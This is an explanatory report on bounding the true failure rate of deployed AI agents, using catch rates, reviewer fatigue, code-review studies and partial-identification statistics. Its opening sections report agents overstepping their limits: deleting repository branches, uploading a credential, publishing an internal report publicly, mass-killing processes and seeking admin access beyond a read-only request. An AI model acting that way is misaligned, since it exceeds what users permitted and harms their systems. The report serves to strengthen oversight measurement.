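# Bounding the true failure rate of deployed AI agents when human oversight effort varies

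## Why is the number of recorded failures not the failure rate?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to run code, call other software and send messages. It works through a task in many steps while a person watches closely, loosely or not at all. Organisations that deploy agents often keep a log of what goes wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps one for its own staff's use of agents, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some entries. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a production database.

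A failure appears in the log only if the agent fails and somebody notices and writes it down. Dividing the number of entries by the amount of work therefore gives the rate of recorded failures, and comparing that rate with last quarter's can't by itself show whether the agents are getting safer. Ecologists counting animals and auditors counting errors face the same problem, known as imperfect detection, and much of the statistics relevant to agents comes from fields like theirs.

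### What counts as a failure

A failure rate has to be measured per unit of agent activity, such as an action or a session. An action is a single use of a tool, such as one shell command or one file edit. A session is everything the agent does between receiving a task and handing it back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used both units because each has limitations. When other companies' software calls its models, Anthropic sees individual actions but cannot reliably join them into sessions, so it cannot tell what a series of harmless-looking actions adds up to. A random sample of actions also overrepresents deployments that take many actions per job, such as coding. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but those sessions cover only that product.

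Per-action and per-session failure rates can differ greatly. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 contains a failure and every session has 50 actions. If failures are independent, about 4.9% of sessions contain at least one. If failures are so concentrated that a session with any failure has one in all 50 actions, the share is 0.1%.

The number of recorded failures also depends on how failure is defined. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their own working definition includes both events that caused harm and near misses. The OECD separates these, defining an "incident" as an event that leads to harm, such as injury or property damage, and a "hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to an incident (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI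 incidents*). Whether the user authorised the action also matters. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded flagged sessions separately for how severe the harm was and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which distinguishes a deletion the user ordered from one the agent initiated.

A person or an automated check can often block an agent's action before it takes effect, so the number of failures depends on whether we count attempts or only harm that occurred. Anthropic describes three actions inside the company that its automated check blocked, which would count as three failures by the first measure and none by the second. One agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and queued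 deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The third was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to get full administrative control.

When a human reviewer denies a dangerous command, the denial both prevents the harm and leaves a record of the attempt, so the failures a company has on record depend partly on what its reviewers catch. Anthropic, for example, collected 52 real examples of agents overstepping from sessions where an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The collection could not include a bad command that an inattentive employee approved and nobody flagged later.

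From here on, we count a failure as soon as the agent attempts it, whether or not anyone stops it. If we counted only harm that took effect, better review would both lower the failure rate and raise the share of attempts that get recorded, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

### From failures to records

The **true failure rate**, θ (theta), is the share of sessions, or of actions, that contain a failure, whether or not anyone noticed it. The **recorded failure rate**, r, is the share with a failure that somebody noticed and logged. The **catch rate**, s, links the two. It is the probability that a failure is logged, given that it happened. Medical statisticians call this sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall.

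The catch rate depends on **oversight effort**, e, the amount of attention a reviewer gives a piece of agent work, from none to careful review. Oversight effort can be very close to none. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from company disclosures that less than 0.01% of the activity of agents working inside leading AI companies reaches human safety review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them.

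A failure is recorded only if a person or a system looks at the work, recognises the failure and passes it on until it reaches the log, and any of these steps can fail. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report "end-to-end detection efficacy", which accounts for gaps in monitoring and for mistakes by both monitors and human reviewers. This measure is close to s. They found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

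Suppose for now that every recorded failure is a real one. Then, for work reviewed at effort level e,

r(e) = θ(e) × s(e).

The probability that a session produces a recorded failure is the probability that it contains a failure times the probability that a failure, once it has happened, gets into the log. The true failure rate is also written as a function of review effort, e, because reviewers may not spread their attention at random. If they save careful review for risky tasks, the carefully reviewed work actually contains more failures. This dependence of effort on risk is called **selection**.

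A **false alarm** is a log entry that records a failure where none occurred. If f is the share of failure-free work that somebody logs as a failure, the full equation is r = θs + (1 − θ)f, and the second term can be much larger than the first when failures are rare. In Anthropic's tests on real traffic, its automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If, hypothetically, 100 of 100,000 actions were failures, a check with that 0.4% error rate would block about 400 harmless actions. If every block were logged, about four in five entries would be false alarms, even if the check caught every real failure. Somebody therefore has to confirm the entries in a log of raw blocks before the simpler equation applies to it.

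### An improvement that did not happen

Even with no false alarms, the equation has one known quantity and two unknowns. A hypothetical example shows how this affects a trend. Suppose the agent fails at a constant rate of 1 in 1,000 permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a command before the agent runs it. Users catch 17% of failures in the first period, when they are fresh, and 5% in the second, when they are tired. Anthropic measured these two catch rates among paid testers early and late in a session.

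| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| True failures | 100 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 17% | 5% |
| Recorded failures | 17 | 5 |
| Failures nobody stopped | 83 | 95 |

Recorded failures fall by 71%. A manager who saw only the log would report a large gain in safety, although the agent behaves as before. If a catch here means a denial, and nobody intervenes later, the number of failures that take effect (bottom row) rises by 14%.

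Something similar happened in American hospitals, but in the opposite direction. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) twice estimated what share of hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, were harmed by their care. For the second estimate, nurses screened the records of 770 randomly chosen patients, and physicians examined the records that looked suspicious. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* put the share at 27% in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018.

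The share of harm events that hospitals captured changed much more. In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that those systems picked up 14% of harm events. In 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reported that hospitals had failed to capture half of the events in the office's 2018 sample. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 events, hospitals had not captured 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. The captured share was therefore between 35% and 51%.

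By this report's rough calculation, which multiplies these figures and treats each harmed patient as one event, hospitals captured about 4 harms per 100 patients in the earlier period and 9 to 13 in the later one. Somebody with only the hospitals' records would have concluded that harm had at least doubled, when by the inspectors' measure it had barely changed. Part of the increase arises because the 2012 figure covers only incident reports, while the 2025 figure includes other surveillance. The records also depend on how staff define harm, since they often left out events because they did not regard them as harm. The inspectors' own count is incomplete too, because a harm that the nurses' screening missed would usually never have reached a physician, but it presumably captured most harms.

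### Why a bigger log does not settle it

Collecting more data would make the manager more confident in an improvement that did not happen. Counts as small as 17 and 5 are sensitive to **sampling error**, the chance difference between a finite batch of observations and the process that produced it. If failures and catches occur independently, a count that averages 17 typically strays from its average by about 4, and a count that averages 5 by about 2. With ten times as much data, the expected counts are 170 and 50, which typically stray by about 13 and 7, so the measured fall is likely to be closer to 71%.

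Tjalling Koopmans named the other kind of ignorance, the identification problem, in 1949. As Manski (2022) retells it in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, the idea is to ask what would still be unknown if we knew the probability distribution of the observations exactly, which no finite amount of data can tell us. A quantity is **identified** if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, however large the sample has to be. Otherwise there is an identification problem, and "more of the same kind of data" will not solve it.

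In the invented calculation, unlimited data from the first period would show that r is exactly 17 per 100,000 prompts, but would not determine θ. The same r results from a true rate of 0.1% with a catch rate of 17%, a true rate of 0.017% with a perfect catch rate, or a true rate of 1.7% with a catch rate of 1%. The log would look the same in all three cases, even though the true failure rate in the last is a hundred times that in the second.

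Manski suggests either making stronger assumptions or collecting a different kind of data. An analyst could assume, for instance, that reviewers catch at least some minimum share of failures. This is free, but the assumption may be false. The analyst could instead have experts re-examine randomly chosen sessions, but this costs money, and the experts may also miss some failures.

### An invented deployment

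To compare the methods on equal terms, this report uses a single example, an invented company that runs 100,000 agent sessions in a month. Failures are counted by session, so a session with several failures counts once. Reviewers check some sessions carefully, skim others, and leave the rest unreviewed. Failures in unreviewed sessions are logged only if they come to light later, for example when a colleague notices that a file is missing.

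| Oversight effort | Sessions | Recorded failures | Recorded failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| Light review | 50,000 | 150 | 0.3% |
| No review | 40,000 | 20 | 0.05% |
| All sessions | 100,000 | 250 | 0.25% |

All 250 records count as real failures unless a calculation explicitly drops that assumption.

The overall 0.25% is an average of the three rates, weighted by the number of sessions at each level of effort, so it changes when the company reassigns its reviewers. If 5,000 sessions went from careful to light review next month, and each level kept its recorded rate, the number of recorded failures would fall by 10%, to 225, without any change in the agents.

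The recorded failure rate under careful review is 16 times the rate under no review. This may be because careful reviewers catch more of the failures that occur. Suppose 1% of sessions contain a failure at every level of effort, and the catch rates are 80% for careful review, 30% for light review and 5% for none. These assumptions reproduce the table exactly and imply 1,000 failures, of which 750 went unrecorded.

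Suppose instead that the company sends its riskiest work to its careful reviewers, and that every failure has a 50% chance of being logged, regardless of how the work was reviewed, perhaps because most failures are discovered through their consequences. The true rates are then 1.6%, 0.6% and 0.1%. The table is again the same, but this time the month had 500 failures. Whether 50% is too high a catch rate for unreviewed work is a judgement about how failures are discovered, and the table contains no evidence either way. Collecting the same log for another hundred months would not help, because the data would fit both accounts equally well.

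## How much does oversight effort vary, and what does that do to the catch rate?

The catch rates of 17% and 5% used earlier come from a test of people who approve an agent's commands one at a time. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals.

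People denied the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Sampling error is small, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. The denial rate was 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the commands, so they were not especially obscure.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper that draws on decades of research on automation, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that users who approve prompt after prompt develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. People handle routine decisions by habit and find it hard to switch to deliberate reasoning mid-task.

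The test results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late catch rates come from different people. Anthropic says the swap came "partway through each session" but not whether the vendor chose the moment at random. If the vendor made the swap after a fixed number of minutes, testers who click through prompts quickly would have seen more of them by then, so the late group would contain more fast clickers. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% would reflect who was in the late group rather than how tired they were. Randomly choosing which prompt to swap for each tester would remove most of this problem.

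Other features of the test could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them, and a developer with a production database at stake is probably more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the result in support of its decision to replace manual approval with the automated check. Even if working developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

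### Approvals outside the test

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many of them approve reflexively, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if 1 in 1,000 were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. They may well read plans more closely than commands. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting the work done another way, so we can't attribute the difference between 39% and 3% to effort alone.

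Some users switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Others write rules that approve commands in advance. As of June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command.

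The catch rate is zero in sessions without prompts. If dangerous commands are equally common in sessions with and without prompts, and users catch 13.6% of the ones they are prompted about, they would stop about 10% across all sessions. The rest would be logged only if somebody noticed the consequences.

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have by default used the automated check instead of most prompts. A company that accepted the new default and logged every denied or blocked command would see an abrupt change in its records at that date, even if its agents behaved the same way.

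### How oversight changes with experience

Oversight also changes as people get used to an agent. In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.

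Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the study also mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action. The two groups may also have differed from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

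A company that counted every interruption as a caught failure would also include many sessions in which nothing had gone wrong. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Less attention or a better agent could explain the drop. The agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which is some evidence that the agent improved, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

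### Reviewing finished work

A person who reviews finished work can read the code, run it and ask the agent questions, so we might expect a higher catch rate than at a permission prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In two others, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the error, and in the last two the code was correct. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

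Two participants lacked a usable result for their last task, one of them on a silent defect. Participants repaired 28 of the remaining 71 silent defects, or 39%, but the rate varied widely:

| Silent defects | Share repaired |
|---|---|
| All | 39% |
| Hardest task | 8% |
| Easiest task | 75% |
| First round of three tasks | 28% |
| Second round of three tasks | 51% |
| Beginners in Python | 17% |
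| Advanced programmers | 57% |

The catch rate differs most between tasks. In the easiest, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, which a participant could expose by entering a charge and an equal refund. Other defects were much harder to find. Because the catch rate depends on how hard the failures are to find as well as on the reviewer, it falls if an agent's mistakes become subtler, even when reviewers work as hard as before.

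Participants did much better in the second round, after seeing their results from the first. The share of cases with some check beyond the compulsory one barely changed, from about 92% to 91%, but participants aimed their checks better and interpreted what they found better.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where reviews failed. Participants investigated a task-specific risk in 40 of the 71 cases, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of the 35, they did not realise what the evidence meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 but repaired it in only 26, and they repaired two more defects in other ways.

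A recent failure may also put people on guard. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, catch rates would rise after an incident and fall again during a quiet period, and the difference between bad months and good ones would look larger in the log than it was.

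Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. These ratings mainly helped in comparing one participant's checks with each other. Participants who felt more thorough than usual generally had been, but those who gave higher ratings than others had not necessarily checked more.

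The invented company's careful reviewers recorded 80 failures in 10,000 sessions. If they caught 75% of failures, as in the easiest task, there were about 107. If they caught 39%, there were about 200, and if they caught 8%, there were 1,000. At these catch rates, the true failure rate in the carefully reviewed sessions would be between 1.1% and 10%, depending on the kind of defect the company's agents produce.

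### Measuring effort from logs

A company could estimate review effort from data it already has, such as time on task, but that time includes repairing defects as well as searching for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the five extra minutes are a result of the catch, not its cause, because people who found the defect then spent time repairing it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the association held after they adjusted for the round and the task's position, but that adjustment cannot separate searching from repairing. A study could do so by measuring only the time until the reviewer first notices the defect. It could also time people on work without defects and test whether those who take longer there catch more defects elsewhere.

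Cursor travel, cursor speed and typing rate did not distinguish catches from misses, but pauses did. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on defects they repaired and 43% of the time on defects they missed. They may have been reading and thinking, but the repair confounds this measure too, because a participant who has asked the agent for a fix stops typing while waiting for it.

Data from real code reviews have similar problems. Programmers usually propose changes to shared code as a **pull request**, which others can inspect before merging it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Comments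 on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' first reviews and their latest. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that requests waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. If so, a manager who measured effort by elapsed time would have concluded that it had more than tripled when it had fallen.

Over the same reviews, approvals rose from 28% to 42%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. A request for changes is roughly a recorded failure, so r halved, and a change in either θ or s could explain that. Yu and colleagues favour declining scrutiny as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But they had no direct measure of code quality, and all four agents they compared received updates during the period. If the code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment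 less.

Counting comments is no more reliable. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than people's did, and takes this as a sign of more active reviewers. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of agents' pull requests drew no review comments, against 38% of people's. The two papers use different samples and measures, but comments written by software may also inflate the counts. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) sorted 39,122 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that agents had written 72% of them. Of the comments by people, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test. The rest included remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks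 good to me").

The wording of comments might reveal more than their number. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) proposed that reviewers' comments would show less effort before their approvals rose, but hand-designed measures of the text did not track the change. One explanation it gives is that reviewers focus on different things, such as names, tests or documentation, so no single measure suits them all. The paper also compares each reviewer's comments with their own earlier ones, which, like the thoroughness ratings in *Looks Fine to Me*, avoids judging one reviewer by another's habits.

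### Which work gets reviewed

Of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests to popular projects that Duma and colleagues studied, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and only 16% showed any human participation. People may have looked at some of the others, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. These shares also depend heavily on which projects are included. In projects that also had pull requests by people, 29% of agents' requests had no recorded review, and about 30% of requests showed human participation, whether an agent or a person wrote them.

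Agarwal and colleagues studied merged pull requests in 2,860 projects and found that in mid-2025, over half of agents' merged requests had received no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% for requests written by people. This could still be consistent with the declining scrutiny that Yu and colleagues describe, because more requests may now get a reviewer while each experienced reviewer looks less closely.

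Even the question of whether agents' code gets an independent review has no simple answer. On average across projects, the only person involved in 40% of agents' merged requests was the developer who had set the agent to work. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer of the agent, then about 66% of agents' requests had independent review, against 48% of those written by people. If the developer counts as the author, the figure for agents falls to about 25%. (These totals add up the shares that Agarwal and colleagues publish.)

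Whether people review an agent's change also depends heavily on the type of change. Among projects that merge some requests without review, people skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the unreviewed share varied only between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide whether to review an agent's change based on how risky it seems.

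Changes that affect security appear to follow the same pattern. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests took a median of 3.92 hours to close, compared with 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for their other pull requests. Some of the gap may come from which agent did the work. Only 1.3% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex concerned security, compared with 10% of those from GitHub's Copilot. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that, in the same collection of pull requests, projects typically decided on Codex's in under an hour and on Copilot's in 13 hours.

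By contrast, Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one review was the strongest predictor that a project would merge an agent's pull request. They suggest that reviewers put their effort into changes that already look viable. If so, the reviewed pull requests may have been better than the rest even before review.

More complex tasks can also get less human review. Anthropic used Claude to classify individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately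 from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Extrapolating from carefully reviewed sessions can overestimate or underestimate total failures, depending on which sessions get careful review. Suppose the invented company knows that its careful reviewers catch 80% of failures, as in the first account of its log. The true failure rate in the sessions they review is then 1%, and applying that rate to all 100,000 sessions gives 1,000 failures. That estimate is too high if the company sends its riskiest sessions to careful review, as many software projects seem to, but too low if its reviewers mostly check short, simple sessions because the long ones are too hard to follow.

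## What do the logs establish without further assumptions?

The invented company can work out the lowest and highest true failure rates compatible with its log, instead of extrapolating from the sessions it reviewed carefully. These **bounds** depend on what it assumes about its reviewers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes a standard approach in which the analyst starts from the data alone, adds assumptions one at a time, and reports how much each one narrows the range. Readers can then see which part of the conclusion comes from the data and which from the assumptions.

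### Bounds without false alarms

If all 250 recorded failures are real, at least 250 of the 100,000 sessions contained a failure, so θ is at least 0.25%. The other 99,750 sessions have no recorded failure, either because nothing went wrong or because nobody noticed. If we know nothing about the catch rate, every one of them could have contained a failure, so θ could be as high as 100%.

To lower the upper bound, the company has to know something about what its reviewers catch. Suppose careful reviewers catch every failure. Then the 10,000 sessions they reviewed contained exactly 80 failures, and the other 90,000 sessions contained between 170 failures, the number on record, and 90,000. The total is between 250 and 90,080, so θ is between 0.25% and 90.08%.

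The economist Charles Manski derived this kind of bound in 1989 for surveys with missing answers. In his example, as Molinari retells it, researchers interview a sample of homeless people and try to find them again six months later to learn what share have a home. If they find 60% of the sample, and half of those have a home, then at least 30% of the sample do. The missing 40% could all be homeless or all have homes, so the share with a home is between 30% and 70%. The range is always as wide as the missing share. The company is missing the outcome for the 89,830 sessions that had neither a careful review nor a recorded failure, so its range is 89.83 percentage points wide.

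Analysts often avoid such a wide range by assuming that data are "missing at random". Here, that would mean the other sessions fail as often as the carefully reviewed ones, so the true failure rate would be 0.8%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It would be credible if the company chose sessions for careful review by lottery, but not if it chose them by risk.

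Perfect careful review isn't credible either, given that participants in *Looks Fine to Me* repaired only 39% of silent defects. A weaker assumption is a **floor on the catch rate**, a minimum probability that a failure gets recorded. If reviewers catch at least half of all failures, each recorded failure stands for at most two real ones. In general, r = θs, so if s is at least a, then θ is at most r/a. Suppose the floors are 50% for careful review, 10% for light review and 2% for none. Leaving sampling error aside for now, we get:

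| Oversight effort | Recorded failures | Floor on the catch rate | Most failures possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 80 | 50% | 160 |
| Light review | 150 | 10% | 1,500 |
| No review | 20 | 2% | 1,000 |
| All sessions | 250 | | 2,660 |

The true failure rate is now between 0.25% and 2.66%. Both earlier accounts of this log, with 1,000 and 500 failures, satisfy the floors, so we can't use the floors to determine which is right.

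The upper bound depends much more on the floors for poorly watched sessions than on the floor for careful review. If the company removes the 2% floor for unreviewed sessions, all 40,000 of them could contain failures, and the upper bound rises to 41.66%. If it lowers the floor for careful review from 50% to 8%, which is the repair rate on the hardest task in *Looks Fine to Me*, the upper bound rises only to 3.5%. The company would therefore learn far more about its overall failure rate by measuring how often failures in unreviewed work come to light, for instance by planting some, than by showing that its best reviewers are good at catching failures.

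The upper bound also depends on the log showing how each session was reviewed. Without that information, all 250 records could have come from unreviewed sessions, where each record may represent 50 failures, and the upper bound would be 12.5%.

### Bounds with false alarms

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give bounds that don't require every record to be real. They study language models that label items, for example as toxic or harmless, when nobody knows the true labels, but the algebra is the same for people who review agents. Let w be the share of sessions that reviewers flag as failures and a the floor on the catch rate. Let b be a floor on the correct-clearance rate, the share of failure-free sessions that reviewers leave unflagged. Then

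(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a,

where a lower bound below 0 becomes 0 and an upper bound above 1 becomes 1.

Both bounds follow from the equation for the recorded rate, w = θs + (1 − θ)f, where s is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. False alarms can only add to the flags, so w ≥ θs. The catch rate is at least a, so w ≥ θa, and dividing by a gives the upper bound, θ ≤ w/a. For the lower bound, the catch rate is at most 1 and the false-alarm rate is at most 1 − b, so w ≤ θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b) = 1 − b + bθ. Solving for θ gives θ ≥ (w + b − 1)/b.

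Chen and colleagues also prove that these bounds are **sharp** for yes-or-no flags, meaning that every value between them is compatible with the flag rate and the two floors. No other analysis of the same information could narrow the range. Graded scores can contain more information. In one of their simulations, where the true share was 65% and each item had a score from 0 to 5, the average score gave a range of 38% to 81%, and the full distribution of scores narrowed it to 48% to 78%.

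Allowing for false alarms doesn't change the company's upper bound, but even a low false-alarm rate can reduce the lower bound to zero. The company's log has w = 0.25%. If reviewers wrongly flag at most 0.1% of failure-free sessions, the lower bound falls to 0.15%. If they may wrongly flag up to 0.25%, it falls to zero, because 250 false alarms in 100,000 failure-free sessions could account for every flagged session. The log therefore establishes that the agents failed at all only if reviewers wrongly flag fewer than 0.25% of failure-free sessions. Anthropic's automated check, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, would exceed that limit if its error rate per session were the same.

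False alarms matter less when what is being counted is common. Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on 1,000 responses, 65% of which were toxic according to experts. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, flagged 56.2% of the responses. It caught 79.5% of the toxic ones and correctly cleared 87.1% of the others. If these two rates are used as minimums, the bounds on the toxic share are 49.7% and 70.7%, which contain the experts' 65%. If only 1% of the responses had been toxic, a model with the same error rates would have flagged about 14% of them, nearly all wrongly. The upper bound would be 17%, and the lower bound would fall to zero if the minimum rate for correctly clearing responses were one percentage point lower.

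Two other models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, labelled the same responses. When Chen and colleagues kept track of which model raised each flag, they got the range of 49.7% to 70.7%. When they kept only the number of flags per response, the range widened to 34.8% to 73.1%. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only the number of flags was available, and the upper bound was 100%. A company with several reviewers or monitors should therefore log which one raised each flag.

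The company can restore most of its lower bound easily by rechecking the 250 records it already has. If the recheck shows that at least 90% of them are real failures, there were at least 225 failures, and θ is at least 0.225%. There is no equally easy check for the upper bound, because any missed failures are among the 99,750 sessions without a record.

These results belong to an older literature on erroneous data. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed that analysts can often bound a quantity even when errors leave it unidentified. One simple way is to cap the total share of errors. If at most 1% of the company's sessions have the wrong label, the true failure rate is within one percentage point of the recorded 0.25%, so it is at most 1.25%. But when failures are rare, setting this cap comes close to assuming the answer.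 A missed failure is itself a wrong label, so assuming that at most 1% of labels are wrong already assumes that reviewers missed failures in at most 1% of sessions.

Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, instead limits the probability of each kind of error and finds that this can narrow the range a great deal. Yes-or-no records can have only two kinds of error, missed failures and false alarms, so the floors a and b are limits of this type. A company can estimate them without already knowing θ. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) combined limits like these with bounds for missing data to study poverty rates when some incomes were missing and others were wrong.

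### Why a vaguer assumption does not help

A manager who is reluctant to name a floor might prefer an assumption that sounds safer, such as that reviewers flag failures at least as often as they flag failure-free sessions. Chen and colleagues prove that this adds nothing. They begin with the case of no assumptions at all, including about false alarms, where the proof takes two lines:

Suppose reviewers flag failures and failure-free sessions at the same rate, w.

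Then the overall flag rate is θw + (1 − θ)w = w, whatever θ is.

If reviewers picked 1 in 400 sessions at random to flag, the company would have the same log whether none or all of its sessions failed. The log alone is therefore consistent with any failure rate θ from 0 to 100%.

The manager's assumption doesn't exclude the lottery, because "at least as often" includes "equally often". Even "strictly more often" wouldn't help, since the difference could be arbitrarily small. To narrow the range, the manager has to assume a numerical limit, such as a minimum catch rate or a maximum false-alarm rate. The earlier assumption that every record is real did this by setting the false-alarm rate to zero, which gave the lower bound of 0.25%.

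The same proof covers several reviewers per session, as long as their errors could coincide. Chen and colleagues show that more sessions don't help either. Their result applies to any method that allows for uninformative reviewers and produces an interval containing the true rate at least 95% of the time. If the reviewers really are uninformative, such a method must return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time, regardless of the sample size.

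### Sampling error

The bounds so far leave out sampling error. To bound the failure rate of the process that produced this month's sessions, we need a margin on each bound. The margin depends on the bound's **standard error**, the typical distance between an estimate and its average over many repetitions. If failures and catches are independent across sessions, the standard error is about 0.016 percentage points for the lower bound of 0.25% and 0.26 points for the upper bound of 2.66%.

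An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of an estimate, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that the interval can extend less far when we are estimating bounds on the true rate. If the bounds are far apart, the true rate can be close to at most one of them. If it is close to the upper bound, the interval will miss it only if our estimate of that bound is too low, so we can allow the full 5% chance of error on that side, which requires 1.64 standard errors. Since we don't know which bound the true rate is near, we use 1.64 standard errors at both.

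For the company, this gives an interval of 0.22% to 3.08%. To cover the entire range between the bounds with 95% confidence, not just the true rate, the company would have to use 1.96 standard errors, which would raise the upper end to 3.16%.

When the range is narrow, the true rate can be near both ends at once, and 1.64 is too small. Imbens and Manski therefore choose the multiple C to satisfy

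Φ(C + Δ/σ) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, Δ is the estimated width of the range, and σ is the larger of the two standard errors. If the range shrinks to a point, Δ is zero and C is 1.96. The company's range is more than nine times as wide as its larger standard error, so the first term is practically 1 and C is 1.64.

Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, adds that this method is valid, under some technical conditions, if the upper estimate can never fall below the lower one. Analysts can check this ordering before they see any data. It holds for the company because each record adds one failure to the lower bound and at least two to the upper bound.

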